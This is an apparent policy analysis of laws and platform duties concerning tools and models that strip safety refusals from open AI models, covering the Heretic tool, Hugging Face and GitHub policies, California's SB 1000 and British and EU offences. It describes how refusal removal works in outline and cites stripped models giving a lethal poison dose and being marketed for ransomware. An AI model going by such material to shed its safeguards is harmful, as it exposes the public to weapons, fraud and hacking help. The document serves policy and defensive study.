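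A developer that publishes the cost of removing a model's safeguards tells readers little about how many people will end up with a stripped copy. Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing in its first attempt to strip GLM-5.3. If someone released the stripped model and 10,000 people downloaded it, that would come to 44 cents each. Making the model ten times as expensive to strip would raise that to $4.40. Resistance to stripping helps the public only if it stops everyone with the skill and money to try, or delays them long enough to matter.

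A regulator should base any release limit on what the model can do without its safeguards, and use the cost of removing them only as supporting information.

A third figure would help honest developers more than either of the other two. The original developer could fine-tune its model on a few harmless public datasets and report how far refusals fell. A clinic adapting the model would then know whether its safeguards were unusually fragile and how urgently to retest its own version. The figure would tell people who remove safeguards deliberately nothing useful, because they already have better ways to do it.

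Developers would have an incentive to make their models look good, and the easiest way would be to attack the safeguards half-heartedly and report that they held. Regulators could reduce this problem by specifying several types of attack and a minimum budget, and having outside testers repeat part of the work. Illinois's audits and the evaluators proposed in the SAFE draft could both provide this outside check. The testers should also be free to try other attacks, so that developers cannot just train their models to resist only the specified ones.

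Such a duty should depend on the model's capability, because running the full test on a very weak model would waste money. A small developer could run a cheap screening test for dangerous knowledge and stop there if the score was low. The test that uses fine-tuning on harmless data is cheap enough to recommend for any model that its developer expects businesses to adapt.

When a new method of removing safeguards makes a model more dangerous than its developer had thought, the developer should revise the published results and warn hosts and known business users. This is one of the few duties the original developer can still carry out after release.

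## Laws on supplying tools and models that defeat protections

The rules for developers barely apply to people who supply removal tools, because such a tool is not an AI model and its author may never have trained one. But legislators have dealt with comparable tools before. A thief can use a password cracker, but so can an administrator locked out of a server. Legislators tried to distinguish legitimate suppliers of such tools from illegitimate ones in three laws that predate modern language models: the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, Britain's Computer Misuse Act, and section 1201 of the US copyright code.

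### Hacking tools under the Budapest Convention

The Convention on Cybercrime, signed in Budapest in 2001, obliges its member countries to criminalise certain conduct. Article 6 covers producing, selling, distributing or otherwise making available a program "designed or adapted primarily" for committing the offences of illegal access to a computer, illegal interception of data, or interference with data or computer systems.

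The supplier must also act "without right" and intend that someone use the program for such an offence. A prosecutor therefore has to prove both the program's main purpose and the supplier's intent. The Convention's official explanatory report specifies direct intent, so knowing that some customers will misuse a program is not enough. Article 6 creates no liability where the purpose is lawful, such as the authorised testing or protection of a computer system.

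According to the explanatory report, the drafters considered covering only programs made exclusively for crime, but thought prosecutors could almost never prove that crime was a program's only purpose. They also rejected covering every program a criminal might use. They compromised by covering programs made "primarily" for crime, and expected this test to exclude most dual-use tools.

Germany's version of the offence alarmed security professionals when it took effect in 2007. The manager of a security company, a university lecturer and a Linux user complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which dismissed their case in 2009 because the offence did not threaten their work. The judges held that the offence covers only programs developed or modified with criminal intent, not every program that could be used for crime. This intent must be outwardly visible, for example in the program's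 design or advertising.

A general removal tool falls outside Article 6. Heretic, for instance, edits a model on the user's own computer without breaking into any system or damaging anyone else's data. A language model with its safeguards removed is also hard to describe as primarily a hacking program, because it still has many ordinary uses. A model fine-tuned for intrusion and sold to criminals would be much closer to the offence. A model's ability to help with fraud or weapons would not count, because Article 6 refers only to the four computer offences.

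### Belief that misuse is likely

Under section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act, in force since 2008, it is an offence to make, adapt or supply an article, including a program, intending that someone use it to commit or assist a hacking offence. It is also an offence to supply one "believing that it is likely to be used" in that way, so a supplier motivated only by money can be guilty. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

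The section has no research exception. A tester who has the system owner's permission does not commit a hacking offence, so supplying that tester with a tool is lawful. But a supplier who posts the same tool publicly cannot be sure who will download it. The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to consider what the tool does, whether it is widely used for legitimate purposes, and how much thought the supplier gave to who would use it. Its guidance contrasts a tool circulated to a closed, vetted list of security professionals with one posted openly.

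Successful prosecutions have involved suppliers whose customers were obviously criminals. In 2018 Goncalo Esteves received a two-year sentence for running a website where people paid to check whether antivirus programs would detect their malware, and for selling a product that disguised malware. That product defeated a protection, as a tool that removes a model's refusals does, but hiding malware from antivirus programs has far fewer innocent uses.

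Someone who publishes a stripped model that is good at hacking could plausibly commit the belief offence. Much depends on whether "likely" applies to each copy or to all the copies together. In the earlier example of one harmful user per 50,000 downloads, any single copy is very unlikely to assist a crime, but out of a million copies, at least one almost certainly will. If that were enough for guilt, the publishers of most popular operating systems would be guilty too, so a court would probably want evidence that a substantial share of the use is misuse.

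The removal tool's developer is one step further from any attack, because a criminal would have to apply the tool to a capable model and then use that model in the attack. The tool might still "assist" the attack in a loose sense, but without messages or advertising that mention hacking, it would be difficult to prove that the developer believed this was likely.

### Copy protection and section 1201

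Section 1201 of the US copyright code, enacted in 1998, protects the locks that publishers put on digital films, books and software. It forbids supplying a technology if it is designed primarily to get around a lock that controls access, if it has only limited commercially significant use for anything else, or if the supplier knowingly markets it for that purpose. Similar tests apply to technology for getting around locks that prevent copying.

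In a civil case, the plaintiff need not prove that the supplier wanted anyone to infringe copyright. The first two tests depend on the tool. A criminal conviction also requires proof that the supplier acted wilfully and for commercial advantage or private gain. The difference mattered in 2002, when a jury acquitted the Russian company ElcomSoft of criminal charges over a program that removed restrictions from Adobe's e-books.

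The leading civil case concerned DeCSS, a small program that unlocked DVDs. Film studios sued the hacker magazine *2600*, which had posted it online, and in 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order against posting or linking to the program. The court accepted that computer code is a form of speech, but held that the government could regulate what the code did. Tools that remove AI safeguards would raise the same free-speech question in the United States, and this precedent favours regulation. But the order did little to contain DeCSS, because people had already copied it to many other sites.

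The trial judge ruled that a website owner could be liable for a link only if clear and convincing evidence showed that the owner knew what the link led to, knew that the program was unlawful, and meant to spread the program. The later law for hosts of AI models also depends on what the host knows.

Section 1201 has conditional exceptions for encryption research, security testing and some other activities. An encryption researcher must have obtained the protected copy lawfully and tried in good faith to get permission, and may share tools with collaborators but not publish them for everyone. In 2001 Edward Felten's research group at Princeton withdrew a paper on music protection after the recording industry threatened legal action, and presented it months later. Researchers who cannot afford a lawyer may not feel protected by exceptions that require legal advice to use.

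Section 1201 almost certainly does not cover removal tools. An access control must require some information or process, applied with the copyright owner's authority, before someone can reach a protected work. A model's refusal does not meet this test, because the user already has the weights and the blocked answer is usually not the developer's copyrighted work. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against an exemption for research on generative AI, reasoning that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control of their own platforms, not from section 1201.

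| Law | What a case must establish about the supplier | Exception for research or testing | Does it cover a general removal tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Intent that someone use the program for a hacking offence | Authorised testing or protection of a system | No |
| Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | Intent, or belief that such use is likely | None, though testing with permission is not an offence | Only with evidence that the supplier expected hacking |
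| US copyright code, section 1201 | In civil cases, no harmful intent if the tool's design or limited other use is enough | Encryption research and security testing, under conditions | No |

The tests would produce very different results if a legislature copied them into a law on AI safeguards. Heretic would clearly fail section 1201's design test, since its function is to suppress refusals. Under Article 6, its developer, who objects to companies deciding what is acceptable, would not be liable unless a prosecutor could prove that the developer wanted the tool used for crime.

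Another way to control a dual-use product is to check the customers. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) announces a law that requires gene synthesis companies to verify their customers' identities and check the genetic material they send out. A company that rents access to a model with its safeguards removed could run similar checks, but someone who releases the model as a free download has no customer relationship that would allow them.

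### British offences for AI image tools

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on April 29, includes two offences aimed at AI tools. Section 72 covers generators of child sexual abuse images in England and Wales, and the next two sections do the same for Northern Ireland and Scotland. Section 72 makes it a crime to build or modify a thing so that it can create such images or facilitate their creation, or to possess, supply or offer such a thing. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, so a file of model weights qualifies. The maximum sentence is five years.

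Prosecutors do not have to prove that the supplier wanted anyone to create an image. Someone charged with possession or supply has a defence if they prove that they did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what the thing was. Further defences cover preventing or investigating crime, the security services, and the communications regulator Ofcom. Academic research has no separate defence, so an outside researcher would have to argue that the work served to prevent crime.

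This offence is not yet in force. The official text marks all three sections as prospective, meaning the government has not set a date for them to begin.

The other offence, in section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, has applied since June 29, 2026. It covers nudification tools, which make fake intimate images of people. Making, adapting or supplying one carries up to three years in prison, but the offence does not cover merely possessing one. The government added the offence after a proposal in the House of Lords and a commitment in its strategy on violence against women and girls, according to *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026).

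The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant supplied the thing for use as a generator of such images. A supplier who advertises on a website that the tool can undress the person in any photograph cannot avoid liability by claiming a private artistic purpose. Suppliers have a defence if they prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent use without the consent of the person shown.

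These rules separate deliberate removal from accidental loss fairly well. If a furniture company fine-tunes an image model on pictures of sofas and unknowingly weakens its nudity filter, a reasonable person would not think the company had adapted the model for making intimate images. Someone who removes the same filter on purpose and advertises the resulting model for making pictures of real people would struggle to show that they took all reasonable steps, because they removed an existing safeguard.

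It is harder to say whether the offences cover a general tool for removing safeguards from image models. The tool does not produce images itself, but it could "facilitate" their creation, a word used in both offences. The outcome would probably depend on how its author described it and which models it came with. A tool that works only on text models carries even less risk of prosecution, since neither offence covers instructions for weapons or fraud.

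Under both offences, a host is not liable for storing a user's file if it doesn't know what the file is and promptly removes it or disables access once it does. A host need not search everything it stores, but it cannot ignore a credible report. Company directors and managers can be personally guilty if they consented to or connived at the company's offence.

### The European Union's ban

The European Union reached a similar result by amending its AI Act. The amending regulation came into force on July 27, 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, 2026), but its new bans apply only from December 2 (Digital Policy Alert, *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*, 2026).

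Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a Portuguese law firm's summary, describes bans on placing on the market, putting into service or using AI systems that create or manipulate intimate material without consent, or that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. The European Commission had not proposed either ban. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) traces them to the Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament. Under the regulation, altering existing material is not "manipulation" if the change neither exposes more of anyone's intimate parts nor alters the nature of a sexual act.

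The bans are in Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited practices. The Act's general exemption for free and open-source systems does not apply to Article 5, so a supplier cannot avoid the bans by giving a nudification app away. But Article 5 covers AI *systems*, and the Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as an interface. A website that undresses photographs is plainly a system, but a file of weights alone may not be, and a program that strips filters from other people's models is even less likely to qualify. The British offences use the broad word "thing", so they are better suited to suppliers of parts and tools.

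### Why California's AI Transparency Act is the closest case

California's AI Transparency Act, unlike the British and EU rules, deals with what happens between an original developer and someone who later removes a protection from its model. The protection is a hidden label, which the Act calls a latent disclosure. It is machine-readable information in an image, video or sound recording that identifies the AI system that made the content and includes the time and a unique identifier.

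The Act does not require labels on text, so removing a language model's refusals does not breach it. It is still the closest existing law to one on models whose safeguards have been removed, because it places separate duties on the developer, the person who alters the model and the site that hosts it.

The Act's first duties began on August 2, 2026. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), they applied to providers of AI systems with more than one million monthly visitors or users. A provider that licensed its system to others had to require them by contract to keep the labelling function. If it learned that a licensee had disabled that function, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee had to stop using the system. A provider that missed the deadline faced a civil penalty of $5,000 a day.

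### The conflict with irrevocable licences

Revocation is straightforward when a company has sold a licence to a business and can cancel the contract, but it conflicts with the licences that developers commonly use for open models. Apache 2.0, for example, grants every recipient a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright licence and does not require them to keep the labels. Black Forest Labs, a German company, released one of its image models under this licence in 2024. If a company that had used this licence discovered that a user had disabled the labels, the Act would require it to revoke an irrevocable licence.

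Cancelling the licence of someone who altered a model raises practical as well as legal difficulties. Other developers may have built products on the altered version and passed it on. Under a permissive licence, each recipient generally has their own rights, which the cancellation would not affect. The person who lost the licence could also download another copy under a different account.

In June 2026 GitHub joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs in asking California to fix this. Legislators were already considering SB 1000, a bill to amend the Act, but the draft kept the duty to cut off licensees. The coalition argued that the duty would create uncertainty for everyone who builds on shared code, and that it was unnecessary because the Act already applied directly to developers who alter and deploy AI systems. It proposed following an EU code of practice, under which open-source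 developers need only describe good practice to users in their documentation.

All four organisations have an interest in the outcome. GitHub and Hugging Face host models and code, and Black Forest Labs makes image models. A rule that can be met by adding a paragraph to a document would suit them, but it would be little obstacle to someone who had deliberately disabled the labels.

### Replies to the coalition

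In *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, Kühn (2026) rejected the coalition's argument, writing for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that defends free software. Kühn first argued that the widely used AI systems are not free software, and that GitHub had not named any system whose distribution the law would prevent. Kühn is largely right about hosted systems such as GitHub's own Copilot. But the argument does not help a developer that has put model weights under an irrevocable licence, because the licence binds the developer whether or not the model meets any definition of free software.

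Kühn also argued that permissive licences let a distributor add terms. A developer could therefore release its next model with a condition about labels, but could not impose it on people who already had the earlier model.

Other free-software licences, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), require anyone who passes on modified software to keep it free. Kühn noted that the GPL already terminates when someone breaks its terms. If a legal duty prevents someone from distributing the software under those terms, the GPL requires them to stop distributing it. This shows that the law and the licence can coexist, but the software may become unavailable, which is close to what the coalition feared.

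The human rights organisation WITNESS (2026), which helps people preserve video evidence, defended termination for a different reason. It argued that labels are mostly lost after a model leaves its developer, and that ending the licence was the only way to stop a licensee from continuing to use the model without them. If only some AI images carry labels, viewers learn that they can't tell from a missing label whether an image is AI-generated.

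That argument was stronger under the Act as it then stood than under SB 1000, the bill WITNESS supported. The bill would remove the one-million-user threshold, so anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a publicly accessible system would have to label its output. A licensee who publishes a substantially altered model would probably have that duty directly, even if its licence continued.

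WITNESS also pointed out that labels can be lost by accident. One common technology ties the label to a file's exact contents, so cropping or re-saving a picture breaks the link. WITNESS asked for a rule requiring software that makes such edits to add a new label referring back to the old one, but the final law does not include one.

### What became of SB 1000

Governor Newsom signed SB 1000 on September 30, 2026, and it took effect immediately. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) records a Senate vote of 33 to 1 and no registered opposition by mid-June, although TechNet, an industry group, complained that the draft made model developers police their licensees.

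The final text, published by CalMatters (2026), no longer requires providers to revoke a licensee's authorisation. If a provider knows that an identifiable licensee has altered the provider's system so that it no longer complies, the provider must either end the authorisation or send the licensee a notice within 72 hours. A notified licensee has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using and sharing it, including any copies, and must report back. If no report arrives, or the licensee admits it has done neither, the provider must tell the state's Attorney General.

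| | Act from August 2, 2026 | SB 1000 as drafted in the summer | SB 1000 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers covered | Over 1 million monthly users | Any publicly accessible system | Any publicly accessible system |
| Provider's duty on learning of the change | Revoke within 96 hours | Terminate within 72 hours | Terminate or send notice within 72 hours |
| Licensee's duty | Stop using the system after revocation | Stop using or sharing it after termination | Repair it or stop within 96 hours of notice, and report |

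The notice option resolves the conflict with irrevocable licences. A developer that used Apache 2.0 can leave the licence unchanged and send the licensee a notice, and the statute then requires the licensee to stop. If necessary, the developer also reports the licensee. Up to seven days can pass between the provider's discovery and the licensee's deadline. The coalition got its main demand but not the lighter rule it proposed, since a general note in the documentation cannot replace the individual notice.

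The new procedure is also much fairer to people who disable labels by accident. Under the original Act, a company that broke the labelling function during routine changes could lose its licence as quickly as one that removed it on purpose. Now it can repair the fault and keep its licence. Nobody has to prove intent, because an honest licensee will usually make the repair, and one determined to keep the labels off must be reported. SB 1000 also protects some providers who were slow to revoke licences, since a lawsuit filed under the old version cannot continue if the conduct is lawful under the new one.

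People who deliberately remove safeguards can still easily avoid enforcement. A provider has no duty to monitor or investigate its licensees, and it need only act against one who is "identifiable", a term the Act does not define. An anonymous account that can receive messages might qualify, but its owner can ignore the notice, and the Attorney General may not know whom to sue. The earlier Act specified an injunction and legal costs as the remedy against licensees. SB 1000 deleted that clause, so licensees apparently now face the general $5,000 penalty.

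Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) emphasises how many more businesses the Act now covers. As worded, the Act also covers a hobbyist who publishes a fine-tuned image generator. The hobbyist must provide a free tool for checking labels, but SB 1000 lets them do this by directing users to a suitable tool run by someone else.

### Hosts from January 2027

SB 1000 did not change the rule for hosting platforms. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) bars these platforms, from January 1, 2027, from "knowingly mak[ing] available" an AI system that does not add the required labels. It defines a hosting platform as a website or application, of any size, that offers a system's source code or weights for download. The rule therefore covers Hugging Face and GitHub, and probably a university laboratory's download page.

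SB 1000 indirectly made this rule much broader by removing the labelling duty's threshold of over a million monthly users. Previously, a host could ignore most of the models it stored because the duty didn't apply to them. Now a host could be in breach over almost any image, video or audio generator if it knows that the labels are missing.

Labels also often come from software that runs after the model, so a host that offers only the weights may be offering a model that never adds labels, even though nobody has removed anything. The Act requires labels only where technically feasible. That might excuse the developer of such a model, but the hosting rule does not make clear whether it also excuses the host. Courts could sensibly treat weights and labelling software published together as one system. But a cautious host might require every uploader to declare that a model adds labels, or block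 Californians from downloading models that lack a declaration.

The word "knowingly" is the host's main protection under AB 853. The law does not require hosts to test the models they store, and a company with more than two million models could not easily do so. A detailed complaint about a particular model would give the host knowledge that its pictures lack labels, and a description advertising the labels' removal might too. A model whose labeling was removed by accident would normally have neither, so it could stay online until someone checked its pictures for labels.

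AB 853 sets a modest penalty for hosts of $5,000 per violation. The clause that treats each day as a separate violation covers providers, large online platforms and makers of cameras and recorders, but not hosting platforms. It is therefore unclear whether a host that leaves one model up for a year commits one violation or many, and whether each download counts as a separate violation. This will not be settled before the rule takes effect and a prosecutor brings a case under it.

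## Duties for those who publish, sell or host removal tools

California's labelling rule will make hosts responsible for some altered image generators from January 2027, but it does not apply to language models that no longer refuse harmful requests. Hosts' own policies matter more than any statute for those models and the tools that produce them.

### What hosts allow now

Hugging Face forbids content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", and content that attempts to generate malicious code. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to websites' terms, reproduces the clause in *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*. The clause depends on what a model is designed for and does not mention models that lack refusals. The maker of a general-purpose model with its safeguards removed can say that it was designed to answer everything, and that malware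 is only one of the things it will write.

The policy is dated April 10, 2025, and ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* records no change up to October 21, 2026, so the surge in models stripped of safeguards did not lead Hugging Face to rewrite it. More of these models might be covered by a different clause, which requires users to take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that a model could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material before they upload it. Someone who has removed all of a model's refusals has increased that risk. But ConductAtlas labels a clause of this kind as one for Australian users, so it may not bind everyone.

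Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as stripped in July 2026. In early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber use. Stokel-Walker found that the same account still offered another stripped GLM-5.3, which users could download after accepting some conditions. Other accounts openly marketed models for offensive cybersecurity, and one claimed that its model had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed only one of these models.

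Hugging Face may have received a complaint about that model and none about the others. This would fit its *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), which encourages users and model owners to settle conflicts themselves, with the company "intervening only when necessary". The gap between policy and practice extends beyond hacking. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models made to generate pornographic images of female celebrities, which the policy forbids.

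GitHub, which hosts the code of removal tools, is more explicit about what it permits. Under its *Active Malware or Exploits* policy, GitHub allows "dual-use" code, which has both legitimate and harmful uses, and assumes that people publish it with good intentions. It forbids direct support for unlawful attacks. If abuse of a project becomes very widespread, GitHub may require visitors to sign in to see it, and it deletes the project only as a last resort.

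GitHub wrote this policy with malware research in mind, and it fits a removal tool imperfectly because the tool does not attack anyone's computer. GitHub still relied on it when the Financial Times asked about Heretic, replying that source code with potential for misuse has "educational value" and benefits the security community. The Irish Times carried the story as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026).

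Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. It promised to keep the site open to models from every developer and said it could help improve safety and model evaluation. The announcement does not mention models whose safeguards have been removed. Fortune (2026) reports that the chief executives of both companies signed the summer's open letter in defence of open models, so Nvidia is unlikely to want a much stricter policy. But it can afford far more testing than Hugging Face could alone, and it is a more attractive target for a lawsuit.

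### What tool authors and critics say

Heretic's developer told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals only "turns a model into an answering machine", and told NPR that criminals use AI models because models are tools. In May 2026, the developer counted more than 3,500 models made with Heretic, with 13 million downloads in total.

"Answering machine" is a fair description of what removal aims to produce, but in Fafuła's stock market experiment, stripped models also changed in ways unrelated to refusal. How much harm an answer does depends on the question and on what the model knows. The Financial Times used Heretic to strip a Llama model in under ten minutes, and the stripped model then gave the lethal dose of a poison, which the original had refused to do. Toxicology references publish the same figure, so the answer gave little extra help to anyone planning harm. A model that can write a working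 attack on hospital software could do more harm, and Heretic removes its safeguards in the same way.

Andy Arditi, an AI researcher, told Stokel-Walker he felt "a bit torn" about whether hosts should allow models stripped of their safeguards. In the 2024 research behind the technique, Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internal machinery could determine whether it refused. His ambivalence is understandable, because the finding helps researchers understand why safeguards are fragile but also helps others remove them.

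Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could strip a model's safeguards themselves. He objects to free distribution on a mass scale, which he says makes Hugging Face "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Tech Against Terrorism wants duties to apply along the supply chain, both to hosts and to companies that run models for customers. It considers those companies especially well placed to check customers who use stripped models heavily.

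Some malicious users appear to have noticed these products. NPR reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" model. When a member of a cybercrime forum asked how to get round a model's safeguards to make scam calls, another member recommended Heretic. Both remarks are anonymous, and neither establishes that anyone carried out a crime, but they make it harder for suppliers to say that misuse is purely hypothetical.

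### Publishing code as free expression

Any American law on removal tools would face a challenge under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The argument goes back to Daniel Bernstein, who as a graduate student in the 1990s wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, for which export rules required a government licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that source code was speech and that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before publishing. American courts are very reluctant to allow prior restraints.

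The Bernstein opinion is well known, but its force as precedent is limited. Lawfare recounts that the court withdrew it to rehear the case, and that the government then settled and let Bernstein post the code. Other courts still adopted its reasoning. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court protected encryption source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. AEI's *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* quotes the court in the DeCSS case, which also treated code as speech because it often conveys information that a person can understand and assess.

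A recent gun case has made the protection less certain. Defense Distributed publishes computer files for making firearms with a 3D printer. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) says that New Jersey made it a crime in 2018 to give such files to anyone but a licensed gun manufacturer. The company sued, and the Third Circuit ruled against it in February 2026 in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). The judges accepted that code can be protected speech, but according to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), they found that the company had not offered enough facts to prove its own code was expressive.

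Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier* (2026), by lawyers who campaign for gun control, welcomes the ruling as confirmation that states can regulate the distribution of such files. However, the ruling binds federal courts in only three states and the US Virgin Islands, and it may not last. Knapp's *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions* (2026) reports that the court refused in April to rehear the case. In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates something is protected automatically or only if it shows further signs of expressiveness.

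A removal tool has a better claim to First Amendment protection than a stripped model. Programmers can read the tool's source code and learn from it how refusal works, which is close to what the court protected in *Junger*. Nobody can read the billions of numbers in a model's weights that way. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. It also classifies restrictions on the open release of models as a prior restraint, so requiring publishers to ask permission would be legally risky even if the law applied only to weights.

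A legislature can still regulate much of what suppliers do without restricting the code. American law does not protect misleading commercial claims or advertisements for illegal transactions, and a state can require businesses that sell access to a model to check their customers. Courts can also use what a supplier wrote as evidence of intent, as the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Cox* illustrates. This approach works best against companies. A hobbyist who gives away a tool and says nothing about crime is neither selling nor advertising, and even a compulsory warning label would be open to challenge as forced speech.

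A workable set of duties would therefore ask most of people who sell or host, and least of people who only publish code.

### Marketing and labels

A ban on promoting a tool or model for unlawful use would be very easy to obey. Tool authors, makers of stripped models, redistributors and sellers would only have to avoid advertising unlawful uses, and hosts could search for breaches. The ban would stop people who openly look for criminal customers and make suitable models harder for unskilled criminals to find. A publisher could evade it by writing a bland description or moving the promotion to a private chat group.

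The rule needs careful wording because security testers also call their work "offensive". It should allow a model described as suitable for authorised testing, but not one promoted for extorting money from companies. The name of the model Hugging Face removed in October would not have been enough to show that it broke this rule, so the host would have had to read the rest of the description.

Honest labelling takes almost as little effort. Whoever removes a model's refusals could state that they did so, which model they started from, how often the modified model still refuses on a named test, and whether anyone has checked its other behaviour. Redistributors could copy the label automatically, and hosts could add the necessary fields to their upload forms. GitHub already recommends, but does not require, a similar notice and a contact for complaints for potentially harmful research code.

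A compulsory label would mainly protect businesses that would otherwise install a stripped model by mistake. It would not stop criminals, and some may find it useful. But it would give them little new help, since many makers already advertise the missing refusals to attract downloads. Hosts could also use the label to identify models to leave out of general search results.

Uploaders can leave the label off, but hosts could detect many such omissions by testing uploads. The Australian eSafety Commissioner's guide *Hugging Face* says that the platform's partner Protect AI scans models for malicious code and that users can see the results before downloading. Hosts could show a refusal score in the same place.

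Such a score would be a poor reason for automatic deletion. Nvidia counts more than 3 million models on the site. Suppose that 0.4 percent are deliberately stripped, the share that one search of labels found in 2025. Suppose also that a test flags 95 percent of those, along with 2 percent of the remaining models, which lost their refusals by accident, never had any, or gave odd answers.

| | Models | Flagged by the test |
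|---|---|---|
| Deliberately stripped | 12,000 | 11,400 |
| All others | 2,988,000 | 59,760 |
| Total | 3,000,000 | 71,160 |

Only 16 percent of the flagged models would have been deliberately stripped of safeguards. Many of the others would belong to people who didn't know anything was wrong, and they would benefit most from being told. The host should therefore use the score to warn users and ask the uploader about the result. At an invented average of $1 per test, the first pass would cost $3 million, which Nvidia could easily afford.

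### Identified users and customer checks

Hosts could limit downloads of the most capable stripped models to people who prove their identity and give a credible reason. New Jersey's gun law similarly lets people send the files to licensed manufacturers. The remaining stripped GLM-5.3 has a much weaker barrier, because anyone can accept its download conditions by clicking a button. A proper check would take up the host's staff time and remove the anonymity that some journalists and dissidents need.

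Identity checks would deter casual misusers and people who fear investigation, but only while every approved user kept the file private. If each user has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking it in a year, the chance that at least one of 20 users leaks it is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10 percent. With 500 users, it is 92 percent. Restricted downloads therefore suit a few dozen laboratories, and larger groups should use the model on a machine that someone else controls.

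Limiting access to stripped models also achieves little if the original model remains freely available, because an attacker can strip a fresh copy. For a well-funded criminal group, the restriction adds only some delay and the few thousand dollars that stripping costs. It is a much bigger obstacle for someone who lacks the skill to strip a model and would otherwise have downloaded a finished one for free. The duty should apply only where tests have found that a model is dangerous without its refusals, because restricting a small model that writes rude stories would prevent no serious harm.

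Customer checks are more promising, because a company that sells hosted access keeps the weights and can refuse service. Abliteration.ai and similar sellers could verify who a customer is, ask what the work involves, and require evidence of authorisation before allowing the model to help with attacks on real systems. A seller that paid $30 to check each of 2,000 customers would spend $60,000. By Hand's formula, the checks would be worth making if they reduced the chance of a $10 million injury by more than 0.6 percentage points.

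These checks would stop fraudsters who won't give a name and people the company has already banned. A determined criminal could use a stolen identity, set up a shell company, or buy access from an approved customer. Others would run their own copy or move to a seller in a country without such a rule. The duty would still remove the easiest way to use a very large stripped model, which most people cannot run at home.

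Abliteration.ai currently leaves most of this judgement to the customer. In one example on its website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, the system allows a request for attack code "for our red team" (authorised testers) because the request matches the customer's policy. The seller knows only that the customer has described itself as authorised. The site also says the system can send a record of each decision to the customer's own storage, so a criminal customer would be responsible for monitoring its own use.

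### Notices, records and incident reports

Hosts can't examine millions of models closely, but they can act when someone reports one. They would have a duty to review a detailed complaint within a fixed time, tell the uploader, and then restrict, relabel or remove the model, with a right of appeal. Hugging Face already claims the necessary powers. Its policy lets it disable content and suspend accounts, and makes clear violations "subject to immediate action", according to ConductAtlas. The main cost would be expert reviewers, and the main danger would be wrongful removal after complaints from competitors or people who dislike a model.

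Hosts that act on complaints would stop publishers who depend on one account and its reputation, including large redistributors, but anonymous makers could upload the model again under another name or on another site. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, deleted at least 50,000 models that recreated real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* traced copies of some of them to Hugging Face. If 5,000 reappeared there, they were at most a tenth of the deleted models. Deletion may have reduced what was easy to find, though the other models could have moved to sites that nobody searched.

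Hosts could catch identical copies by comparing files, but they would miss compressed copies because compression changes a file completely. It would work better to record which model each upload came from and review all related models when removing one. A host could also follow GitHub's gradual approach by putting a disputed model behind a sign-in while it investigates, which would do less damage than removal if the complaint proves wrong.

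Removing the tools themselves is likely to achieve less. Heretic's developer told NPR about efforts to keep the tool available if hosts act against it, and anyone can store a copy of a small program. Meta tried a narrower measure. AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* reports that Meta sent the Heretic project a legal notice about altered versions of its Llama models, and that the project then removed those versions from every model repository it controlled. The notice worked because the project had a known contact and chose to comply, but it could not remove copies that other people had made. A developer whose licence allows free modification would also have weaker grounds for sending such a notice.

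Sellers and hosts could also keep records and report serious incidents. A seller might keep each customer's identity and a note of flagged requests for 90 days, without storing every conversation. If it learned that a customer had used the model in an attack, it would tell the authorities and preserve the records it had. Storage is cheap, but customers would lose privacy, and sellers whose customers are wary of surveillance would lose some business. Abliteration.ai, for example, advertises "zero retention" by default.

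Records stop few crimes directly, and a criminal can avoid them entirely by running a model offline. They would still deter customers who expect an investigation, and help establish whether stripped models are causing harm, which existing incident totals cannot do. The author of a downloadable tool has nothing to record, because the tool runs on other people's machines. A law requiring the author to keep usage logs would amount to requiring surveillance software.

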